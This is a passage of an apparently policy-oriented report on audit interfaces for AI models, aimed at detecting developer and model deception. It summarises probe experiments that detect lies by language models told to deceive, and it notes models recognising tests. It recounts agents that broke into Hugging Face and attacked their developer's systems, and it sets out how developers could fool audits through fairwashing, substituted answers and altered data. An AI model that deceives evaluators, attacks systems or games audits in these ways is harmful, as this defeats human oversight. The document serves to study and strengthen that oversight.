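Developers will object to some of these fields, so it matters how much each one improves an audit. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published the most direct measurement so far, in which they varied an evaluator's computing power, data (the number of queries) and access to the model's internals.

Their method replaces the evaluator with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the evaluator could obtain and produces an answer to the audit question. The researchers trained a probe for each combination of access, data and computing power, and tested it on unseen examples. They ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance, then looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. If a probe with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and deep access, an evaluator can trade one for the other.

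The probe first received only the model's final answer. The score or probabilities behind the answer were then added, followed by the activations of the hidden layers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between input and output. The probe's size, measured by its number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, stood for computing power.

The first task was to estimate unfairness, meaning how differently a classifier treats two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the fairness gap is 0.15. For a model *f* and a group label *a*, the gap is |E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0]|, the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps on artificial data, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each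 estimate.

Access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, or one to three percentage points. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so an evaluator who can see the outputs already has the relevant information and mostly needs more of it.

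**Catching substituted answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender might do this to hide an unfair rejection. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers. For each real input, they substituted the closest input that got the opposite answer from the model with about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen substituted response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe that guesses scores 0.50, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1.

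With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. A yes-or-no prediction alone carries no trace of the input that produced it. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard. These averages include probes with very few queries, and more data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

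The value of access here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly, because the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with scores close to zero. They did not test a developer that also forges the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect forgery across many layers to be difficult, but an evaluator would need a good enough probe and many samples to catch it.

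**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Each model had to say whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly judged a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

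The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of the token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Giving the probe access to one of the model's hidden layers improved its score more than giving it 30 times as much data. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Deeper layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The results varied considerably by model, however. From the text alone, a mid-sized probe with 3,000 transcripts scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma,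 so full access helped much more on Mistral.

These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the same probes on three kinds of lie absent from the training data. In two of them, a user with openly harmful aims asked about weapons or cyberattacks. The model denied knowing the answer in one and chose a different option from its usual answer in the other. In the third, the model misdescribed its own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong choices, Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

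More access sometimes made this worse. On the wrong choices, the score was highest with text and token probabilities, then fell somewhat as the probe received hidden layers. Once the probe had hidden layers, more data also lowered its average score on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which appeared in the training examples but not in some of the new ones. A real evaluator would face the same danger, because nobody can collect examples of every way a future model might deceive people.

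The results support some fields of the specification more strongly than others. In fairness audits, a developer could reasonably offer more queries instead of activations. To detect substitution, an evaluator needs at least the raw scores and preferably the layers nearest the input and the output. To detect lies, a single late layer gives most of the benefit, so a developer that refuses to open the whole model could still usefully provide access to that layer. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. This suggests that some audits need more access than any of the fields in the table provide.

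Goyal and colleagues conclude that evaluators can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Charnock and colleagues write that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. They give the example of backdoors, which remain very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the full training data. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly compensate for lack of time, and Goyal and colleagues found that more data did not, on average, replace access to hidden layers in lie detection. Whether a substitute works depends on the audit question, so a developer that offers one should have to show that it works for that question.

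The experiments leave a lot untested. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and researchers had asked for most of the lies. The scores are lower limits on what an evaluator could achieve, because a better probe might get more from the same information. Nobody has yet measured the value of tool-call logs, system prompts or safeguard settings in this way.

### Activations have no agreed meaning

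A button means the same thing in every application, and a ticked box is "checked" on both Windows and a Mac. A model's activations have no such standard meanings. If the 2,000th number in a late layer is 0.7, nobody can look up what that means, and the number in the same position may mean something unrelated in the next version of the model. So it is reasonable to ask whether a law can require developers to supply something that no one can define.

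The objection doesn't apply to most of the specification. A version number, a system prompt and a tool-call log mean what they appear to mean, and a token probability has an exact mathematical definition. The objection is harder to dismiss for reasoning text. Anyone can read it, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* noted in 2024 that the explanations language models give for their answers tend not to match how the models reached them. Plain English could mislead an evaluator more easily than a column of numbers, because the numbers obviously need interpreting.

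The specification can define which activation data the developer delivers and leave the interpretation to evaluators. It could name the layer, the part of the text the values belong to, and the numerical format. Goyal and colleagues worked with four language models that had between 40 and 80 layers, so they identified layers by relative depth. "97% of the way through" meant layer 39 in Mistral and layer 78 in Llama. They also averaged the values over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, regardless of the model's size. The same procedure worked on all four models, although nobody had defined what any single number meant.

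Accessibility APIs provide some information without interpreting it. For example, they give an element's boundary as screen coordinates, and the application doesn't have to explain why the element is there or what its position implies. Different assistive tools can use the coordinates for different purposes.

Leaving the interpretation open is practical because methods for reading internals are changing quickly. The 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview came from probes and a tool that puts activations into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic later used another method, natural language autoencoders, and found signs that a model had recognised a test 16% of the time, though it had never said so. If a law had specified one of these methods, evaluators might now have to use an outdated one. A law that required access to the activations themselves would let evaluators apply both methods and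 compare the results.

However, this reply only answers the objection about delivery. Goyal and colleagues could extract activations from every model in the same way, but they had to train a separate probe for each, and those probes often failed on unfamiliar lies. A screen reader can announce "checked" in an application it has never been used with, but an evaluator who receives activations from an unfamiliar model must first find reliably labelled examples of honest and dishonest responses from that model. Even then, the evaluator may end up with a detector that works on only one kind of lie. A law that set a pass mark based on such a detector would be a mistake, because a developer could meet the mark on the lies in the test set while its model told other kinds undetected.

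## Choosing who builds the interface and keeps it working

A specification is useless until someone writes the code that delivers its fields, and that code will need repairs whenever the model or the software around it changes. There are three main ways to arrange this work. Each developer could write its own audit interface, or shared software that many developers use could supply one by default. Alternatively, evaluators could work inside the company with the same tools as its staff, without a separate interface.

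The first option is the easiest to write into law. An AI developer knows where it keeps its logs, filters and old model versions, so it could in principle deliver every field. But developers would probably each build a different interface, as happened with the object models of Word and Excel. Five evaluators using 20 different interfaces would have to maintain up to 100 connections, while a common format would require only 20 interfaces and five sets of evaluation tools. Small companies would also find the cost harder to bear, because an interface takes roughly as much work for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion.

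### How toolkits and browsers fill in the tree

An interface toolkit is a library of ready-made buttons, menus and text boxes. When a customer ticks a standard box for gift wrapping at a shop's checkout, the toolkit changes a stored value from "off" to "on". The toolkit's drawing code reads that value and shows a tick, and its accessibility code reads the same value and reports "checked". The application developer writes neither piece of code, and the reported state rarely differs from what is on screen because both come from the same value.

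Browsers do the same with the code of a web page. If the page marks the word "Pay" as a button, the browser takes the role from the markup and the name from the text. If the developer instead attaches click-handling code to a plain block of text, the browser reports the text without the button role.

This arrangement makes repairs easy. When a browser maker corrects a mistake in how its browser reports headings, millions of sites improve with the next update, without any work by their owners. But omissions spread just as widely, as the Unity game engine's did on Android. Toolkits also can't supply information they don't have, such as what a printer icon is for.

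### The Windows logo programme

Microsoft could write the accessibility code for its own controls, but not other companies' programs. Those companies wanted the Windows logo on their packaging, and until 1997 the rules for using it only recommended accessibility features. In June of that year, Bellinger reported that Microsoft had made these features compulsory, with guidelines developed partly with the Trace Center at the University of Wisconsin.

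A tester could check most of the new requirements just by using the program. For example, they could unplug the mouse and see whether every feature works from the keyboard. Checking an accessibility tree takes more effort, which may be why the rules did not require one. Another possible reason is that Microsoft had released Active Accessibility only the month before, so few application developers could have supported it yet.

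The nearest equivalent in AI would be a cloud company that sells access to many developers' models and could refuse to list any model without an audit interface. That might work well on small developers, which need the cloud company's customers. It would put less pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, which also sell directly to the public. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also own stakes in these developers, so they would be setting rules for companies whose success they profit from.

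### Which AI software could act as the toolkit

Several kinds of shared AI software already implement parts of the specification. Most of them work best on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Software | What it can deliver | On which models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Inputs, outputs and tool-call logs from the evaluator's own tests, plus token probabilities and reasoning text if the developer's API supplies them | Any model the evaluator can query, including closed ones |
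| vLLM | Outputs and token probabilities | Open-weight models, or a developer's own model if the developer runs it on vLLM |
| NNsight | Activations at chosen layers, and the ability to alter them | Models whose weights the user can load |
| NDIF | The same as NNsight, over the internet | The open-weight models it hosts |

Inspect is a free evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2024. An Inspect test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving the model those tasks and sometimes tools, and a scorer. Evaluators can run the same test on another company's model by changing a setting, and Inspect logs each message and tool call. Inspect is more like a screen reader than a toolkit, because it runs on the evaluator's side and can only work with what the developer's API returns. Its logs cover only the evaluator's own tests, so they would not have contained the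 commands that OpenAI's agents ran during the Hugging Face break-in.

Model-serving software is closer to a toolkit. Programs such as vLLM load a model's weights and answer users' requests, so they already calculate every activation and token probability. They also receive the system prompt. They could calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and use it to report automatically when a developer swaps one model for another. Like the tick box, these fields would come from data the software needs anyway.

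vLLM already returns token probabilities on request. Activations are harder because of their size. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each of the 80 layers produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a reply of 1,000 tokens would create about 1.3 gigabytes of activations. A single layer would take only about 16 megabytes, and Goyal and colleagues found that one late layer gave most of the benefit in detecting lies. A serving program could reasonably offer one layer by default and the others on request.

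NNsight lets a researcher name a layer in a model and save or replace its values. A model with 70 billion parameters won't fit on an ordinary computer, so NNsight can send the researcher's instructions to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service at Northeastern University funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF runs the model on its own hardware and returns the requested values. Even NNsight has no full equivalent of a standard accessibility role like "button". Two models may use different names for their layers, so a script written for one can fail on the other until someone changes the names in the script.

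NDIF's users don't need to hold the weights. A closed developer could run a similar service in its own data centre, where evaluators could study the activations without the weights leaving it. The most advanced closed models generally run on private serving software, so the developer would have to choose to install the service or be required to by law. For the same reason, better defaults in vLLM would reach many smaller companies before the largest ones. Filters and other safeguards often run as separate programs, which someone would still have to connect by hand.

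### An investigation without a standing interface

The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had no such interface. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work by two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data and run more experiments.

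The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

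The three investigators could not retrieve data from those systems themselves, so they asked OpenAI for what they needed and OpenAI put it together. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and estimated that the data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check them against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

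They also could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

A standing interface would have solved some of these problems. Proper tool-call logs would have included the time of each call, and the investigators could have searched all the transcripts on their first day. A rule on continued access to old versions would have covered the main model, although OpenAI had an understandable reason to cut off access to a model that had just attacked another company. But no interface could have entirely replaced the visit, because the investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together.

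### The offers of September 2026

Within weeks of the investigation, the leading companies offered outsiders much more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give "employee-like access" to teams that would check their safety practices (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

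On 18 September, a coalition of evaluation organisations that includes METR set out what such offers should involve. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It lists five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. No leading AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings.
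- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they reach them.
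- Evaluators should have access equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees.

The last condition covers the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. It also covers candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. This is a version of the parity rule Apollo Research proposed.

Anthropic came closer to this than OpenAI did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Three weeks later the team had results on how much AI is speeding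 up Anthropic's own research, a question that nobody could answer by querying a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents these results, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
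|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Can sample the model at several stages of training and see monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal |
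| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to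 deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair. The evaluators can see things outsiders rarely saw before, such as models partway through training, but they still have much less access than employees.

### Independence, cost, speed and coverage

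Embedded evaluators depend heavily on the company they evaluate. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it provides their devices, computing power and desks. METR's work relies on good relations with AI companies, and during the Hugging Face investigation its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that these pressures affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions.

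Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members share funders and staff with the AI industry. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds gaps in the Forum's standard, AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop a company from influencing an evaluation with the promise of future access. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that sceptics think METR's ties to Anthropic are unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

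These criticisms do not show that any finding was wrong. The one about future access is the most serious, because it applies even to an evaluator with no ties to the industry. A legal right to use a standing interface would weaken the pressure on evaluators, since the developer could not respond to a bad report by refusing access the next time. It would also let a second evaluator repeat the first one's tests. However, evaluators would then rely on an interface that the developer runs and could tamper with.

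Embedding evaluators takes a lot of staff time. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months to examine one set of risks at one company. Computing can also be expensive. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of free API credits in six days because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A standing interface would not remove this cost, but it would let evaluators spread the work over months and use another company's model for the analysis.

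Embedded evaluators have a clear advantage in speed. When a company changes how it trains or monitors its models, its staff tools change too, and the evaluators get the new versions immediately. They can also study a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from embedding, but METR's report supports the point. The main model in the incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-release tests would never have covered it.

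Shared software changes more slowly because its maintainers have to consider all its users. A careless change can break other people's tools, as Microsoft's early changes to MSAA did.

The need to cover smaller developers is a reason to prefer shared software. The widest exercise so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. There are too few evaluators to place a team in every start-up that adapts an open-weight model, but such a start-up could get most of an audit interface through its next vLLM update. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and more independent auditors with limited access.

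The best arrangement probably combines all three. A law could set a common format and require every developer to support the fields that serving software can fill in automatically. Developers would write the remaining parts themselves, such as the connection to their filters. The few companies with the most advanced models would also have to admit embedded evaluators, who could examine unfinished models and talk with staff.

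### Interfaces that their owners also need

Whoever builds the interface will maintain it better if they use it themselves. Accessibility trees long lacked this advantage, but the AI agents that now read them may be changing that. An agent buying a train ticket for a customer may look through the tree for a button called "Pay". If the name is missing, the agent may give up, and the seller loses a sale to a sighted customer. Such losses could affect far more orders than blind customers place, so the seller is more likely to notice them.

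It is too early to tell whether this has improved accessibility trees, because the most recent Android data comes from 2024. The benefit may also be uneven, since an agent that buys tickets needs named buttons and text fields but has less use for the heading levels that help a blind person move around a long article.

AI developers already need several of the fields in the specification. They use logs to find faults, version numbers to manage releases, and monitoring records to catch misbehaving agents. A law could require the audit interface to read from the same records as the company's own tools. If timestamps then went missing from the logs, the company's engineers would have the same problem as the evaluators and would want it fixed.

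Other fields have no regular user inside the company. Once a new model is out, few employees need the old one, and no employee needs the company to formally notify outsiders when the system prompt changes. A developer could let these parts of the interface fail without harming its own work, much as application developers left buttons unlabelled. A regulator should therefore test these fields most often.

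## Checking that the interface tells the truth

A test of an interface can find three kinds of fault. A report may be missing, as when a button has no label. It may be wrong by mistake, as when a programmer copies the code for a "Pay" button, makes the copy cancel the order and forgets to change the name. Or the developer may have falsified it. Accessibility testers have decades of experience with missing and mistaken reports but very little with falsified ones, which rarely benefit an application developer. An AI developer could benefit from falsifying reports, so evaluators need some methods that accessibility testers never had to invent.

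### How testers check accessibility

W3C's mapping specification defines what a browser should report for each kind of web element, so the browser's part is easy to test. Anyone can load a page with a plain button, query the accessibility API, and check that it returns the correct role, which on a Mac is "AXButton". But these tests cover only the browser's translation, so a browser can pass them all and still report a wrong name that the page's developer gave the button.

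Evaluators could test an audit interface in much the same way. A regulator could publish a small open-weight model, along with the activations and token probabilities it produces for a set of inputs. Each developer would load this model into its own serving software and show that its interface returned the same numbers, within rounding error. This would catch mistakes such as a mislabelled layer, but it would not show that the interface returns accurate data for the developer's own models.

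Automated scanners check the website itself. They can easily find an image with no description, but they can't reliably tell whether a description is right, and they leave many questions for a person to judge. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, DeLancey (2015) scanned 17 platforms that supply databases and journals to libraries and checked each against the 16 web requirements then in US federal rules, making 272 checks in total. The scanner could judge only 189 of them (69%), and it may well have caught a smaller share of the actual problems, since DeLancey scanned just three pages of each platform.

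Tests with disabled users find problems that checklists miss. DeLancey cites a 2012 study in which applying the main international web guidelines would have missed more than two-thirds of the problems that disabled users found. In a 2011 study, ten students with at least a year's experience of screen readers tried to search three library databases, find an article and read a page of it. Accessibility barriers caused almost a third of their failures. One common barrier was an article in PDF format that the screen reader could not read.

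### How accurate vendors' own reports are

Most buyers cannot run such tests on every product, so they ask the vendor for an accessibility conformance report. The report is a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, that the vendor has filled in. *How I Evaluate an ACR (VPAT®)* (Roselli, 2026) illustrates the process with a picture of a meat grinder that turns the vendor's claims into the report.

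For each requirement, the vendor states that the product "supports" it, "partially supports" it or "does not support" it, or that the requirement is "not applicable" or "not evaluated". These terms can mislead a hurried buyer. *Understanding Vendor Claims in Accessibility Conformance Reports for Section 508 Conformance* (US General Services Administration, 2023) explains that a product that "partially supports" a requirement does not conform to it. It advises buyers to verify vendors' claims independently whenever possible, for example with the Trusted Tester process, a standard set of manual checks.

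DeLancey used scans to test these reports. Vendors claimed full compliance with 64% of the requirements they considered applicable. The scanner could judge 189 items, and in 37 of them (19.6%) it found a problem where the vendor had claimed full compliance or marked the requirement as not applicable. Sixteen of the 17 reports conflicted with the scans at least once, and the gap was wide on some basic requirements.

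| Requirement | Vendors who claimed full compliance | Platforms where the scanner found problems |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions for images | 53% | 82% |
| Titles for frames (separate panes within a page) | 82% | 76% |
| Usable forms | 75% | 100% |

DeLancey confirmed each problem by hand, so false alarms from the scanner do not explain the result. The true error rate was probably higher than 19.6%, because nobody checked the other 83 items. But the sample is small and more than ten years old, and there is little newer evidence. The consultancy ADA Compliance Pros has since reviewed 28 published reports but tested none of the products.

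The study doesn't show whether the inaccurate claims were mistakes or lies. Vendors have a reason to exaggerate in a conformance report, unlike in the accessibility tree, because the report helps sell the product. But some of the answers look more like confusion. One vendor said its pages met the requirement for a way to skip repeated navigation links because they "can be bookmarked". Another wrote only that its forms "should" work with assistive technology.

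Ten vendors had a report on their website or sent it within a week, but another took nine months, and one had sent nothing after ten months. One vendor forbade the library to scan its platform, although the licence didn't prohibit scanning.

AI developers also publish their own accounts of their models' safety, and Cen and Alur point out that nobody would verify such claims without audits. An audit interface could borrow the "not evaluated" answer from the accessibility form. A developer that never recorded what its filters did with an input should have to say so, because an evaluator could read an empty field as "no filter acted". A developer that marks a field "not applicable" should have to give a reason, since some of DeLancey's vendors used that answer for applicable requirements they had failed.

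A buyer can check a conformance report by trying the product, but an evaluator who doubts an AI developer's data often has nothing to compare it with.

### Fairwashing

Most research on deliberate misreporting concerns fairness audits. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues described a trick called fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines it as building a stand-in model that gives nearly the same answers as an unfair model but presents fair explanations to the auditor. Suppose a lender's model rejects people because of the neighbourhood they live in. The lender writes a short list of rules about income and debt that reproduces most of the rejections, and presents it as the reason for them. An auditor who compares the rules with the decisions will find that they mostly match.

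Later research found that fairwashing can work even when everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards instead of inspecting the model. Researchers have also proved that detecting some forms of fairwashing is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, though a particular fraud may still be easy to spot. These results are a good reason for an audit interface to deliver the activations themselves, as the specification above does, instead of the developer's explanation of them.

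Many researchers now use the word for any manipulation of a fairness audit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them.

### How a few false answers can hide an unfair model

A developer can also cheat by changing the answers it gives the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers it must change. The auditor sends in applications from two groups and compares the approval rates, and the developer passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance, ε. Each false answer changes one group's approval rate by one divided by the size of that group, so false answers in the smaller group have the most effect. If the true gap is *d* and the smaller group has *n*_min members, the developer must change at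 least (*d* − ε) × *n*_min answers, rounded up.

If a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, it must hide 10 points of the gap to pass an audit. With 200 applications from each group, that would take 20 false answers. With 360 applications from one group and 40 from the other, it would take only four, all about the smaller group. A developer that exceeded the tolerance by one point could pass the audit with equal groups by giving two false answers.

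Auditors can test for false answers with canaries, which are questions whose true answers they already know, perhaps from asking them earlier through the public service. If the developer falsifies *m* of the *n* answers and the auditors include *k* canaries, the chance of catching the developer is 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ, where *q* is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a canary. With two false answers in 400, five canaries and a *q* of 0.8, the chance is about 2%.

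Godinot and colleagues therefore propose an audit in which the developer doesn't know which questions count:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large pool of questions.
2. The developer answers the whole pool and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, which would reveal any later change.
3. The auditor picks a random sample from the pool and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from a database's owner which records someone has read.
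4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample.

Suppose the auditor will sample 400 applications from a balanced pool of 2,000. To bring the gap in the pool down to the tolerance, the lender must falsify 100 answers instead of 20. That is still 5% of the total, so a canary is no more likely to hit a falsified answer. But with the pool's gap right at the tolerance, a random sample would show a larger gap about half the time. To pass reliably, the lender has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

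The researchers applied their formulas to data on credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and online hate speech. They assumed a developer that wanted to hide half of its model's unfairness and have an 80% chance of passing. The hidden sample often roughly doubled the chance of catching the developer. For the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, the chance stayed very low even with 50 canaries.

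The real improvement may be smaller. The formula gives a number of false answers large enough to pass with the chosen probability, so a developer willing to take more risk could falsify fewer. In some cases the tolerance was so tight that the formula could not guarantee an 80% chance of passing even if the pool had no gap. An honest developer could fail such an audit by bad luck, so the auditor would need a larger sample.

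The method is fast enough to use, and the developer doesn't have to alter its model. Fetching an answer took about a millisecond from the smallest database the researchers list and under four seconds from the largest, which held eight gigabytes.

Even with the sample hidden, a dishonest developer could answer the entire pool with a fair model built for the audit while its customers kept getting the unfair one. Only the canaries would expose this, because their answers came from another source.

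### How many answers an evaluator has to check

The same reasoning applies to any field in the audit interface. Suppose a developer substitutes a fraction *f* of its answers, and the evaluator has an independent channel that detects a substitution in any answer it checks. A check of one randomly chosen answer finds no substitution with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such checks all find none with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The evaluator therefore catches at least one substitution with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is the canary formula with *q* = 1.

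| Share of answers substituted | Chance that 100 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

For small fractions, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by *f*. Checking therefore works well against widespread cheating but poorly against a few well-chosen lies. In the balanced fairness audit, two of the 400 answers were false, or 0.5%. The formula gives about 600 checks, which is too high because the evaluator never checks the same answer twice. The evaluator would still have to check 311 of the 400 answers for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two lies.

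These checks work only if the channel is independent of the developer. An evaluator who checks the interface against a log that the developer also wrote may find perfect agreement between two false records. In the formula with *q*, if the developer recognises half of the checks and answers those honestly, the number of checks needed at *f* = 2% rises from 149 to 299. If it recognises all of them and answers honestly, no number of checks will catch it.

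The best way to check outputs independently is through an ordinary customer account that the developer cannot link to the evaluator. This does not help with activations, system prompts or tool-call logs, which customers never see, or with models that are not on sale. For those, someone would have to recompute the answer from a copy of the model that the developer cannot alter, or take records directly from the machines that run it. Godinot and colleagues mention secure hardware as another option, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Evaluators can also use the internals to partly check the outputs, as Goyal and colleagues did to detect substituted answers.

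The formula also assumes that the evaluator picks answers at random from everything the developer reported. If the developer lies only about biological weapons, and one answer in 10,000 concerns them, random checks will almost never find a lie. The evaluator should instead take a separate sample from each subject where the developer would gain from lying.

Another assumption is that a mismatch always means a substitution. A language model may give different answers to the same question because it chooses words partly at random, or because the developer updated it between the two queries. If honest answers fail to match 1% of the time, an evaluator who accuses the developer after any mismatch in 100 checks will accuse an honest developer 63% of the time.

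Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject a starting assumption. They compare this assumption to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The evaluator could presume that the developer is honest and decide in advance how many mismatches would be too many. Rejecting the presumption would not prove intent, since a software fault could produce the same mismatches as a lie. If 149 checks find no mismatches, the evaluator can conclude that the developer is probably not substituting 2% or more of its answers, but not that it never does.

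### Models that recognise a test

A regulator can also get a false picture from an interface that reports accurately. Godinot and colleagues describe how this happened to Japanese regulators who searched Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool, for scam advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then saw accurate results from a collection that Meta had altered in response to their searches.

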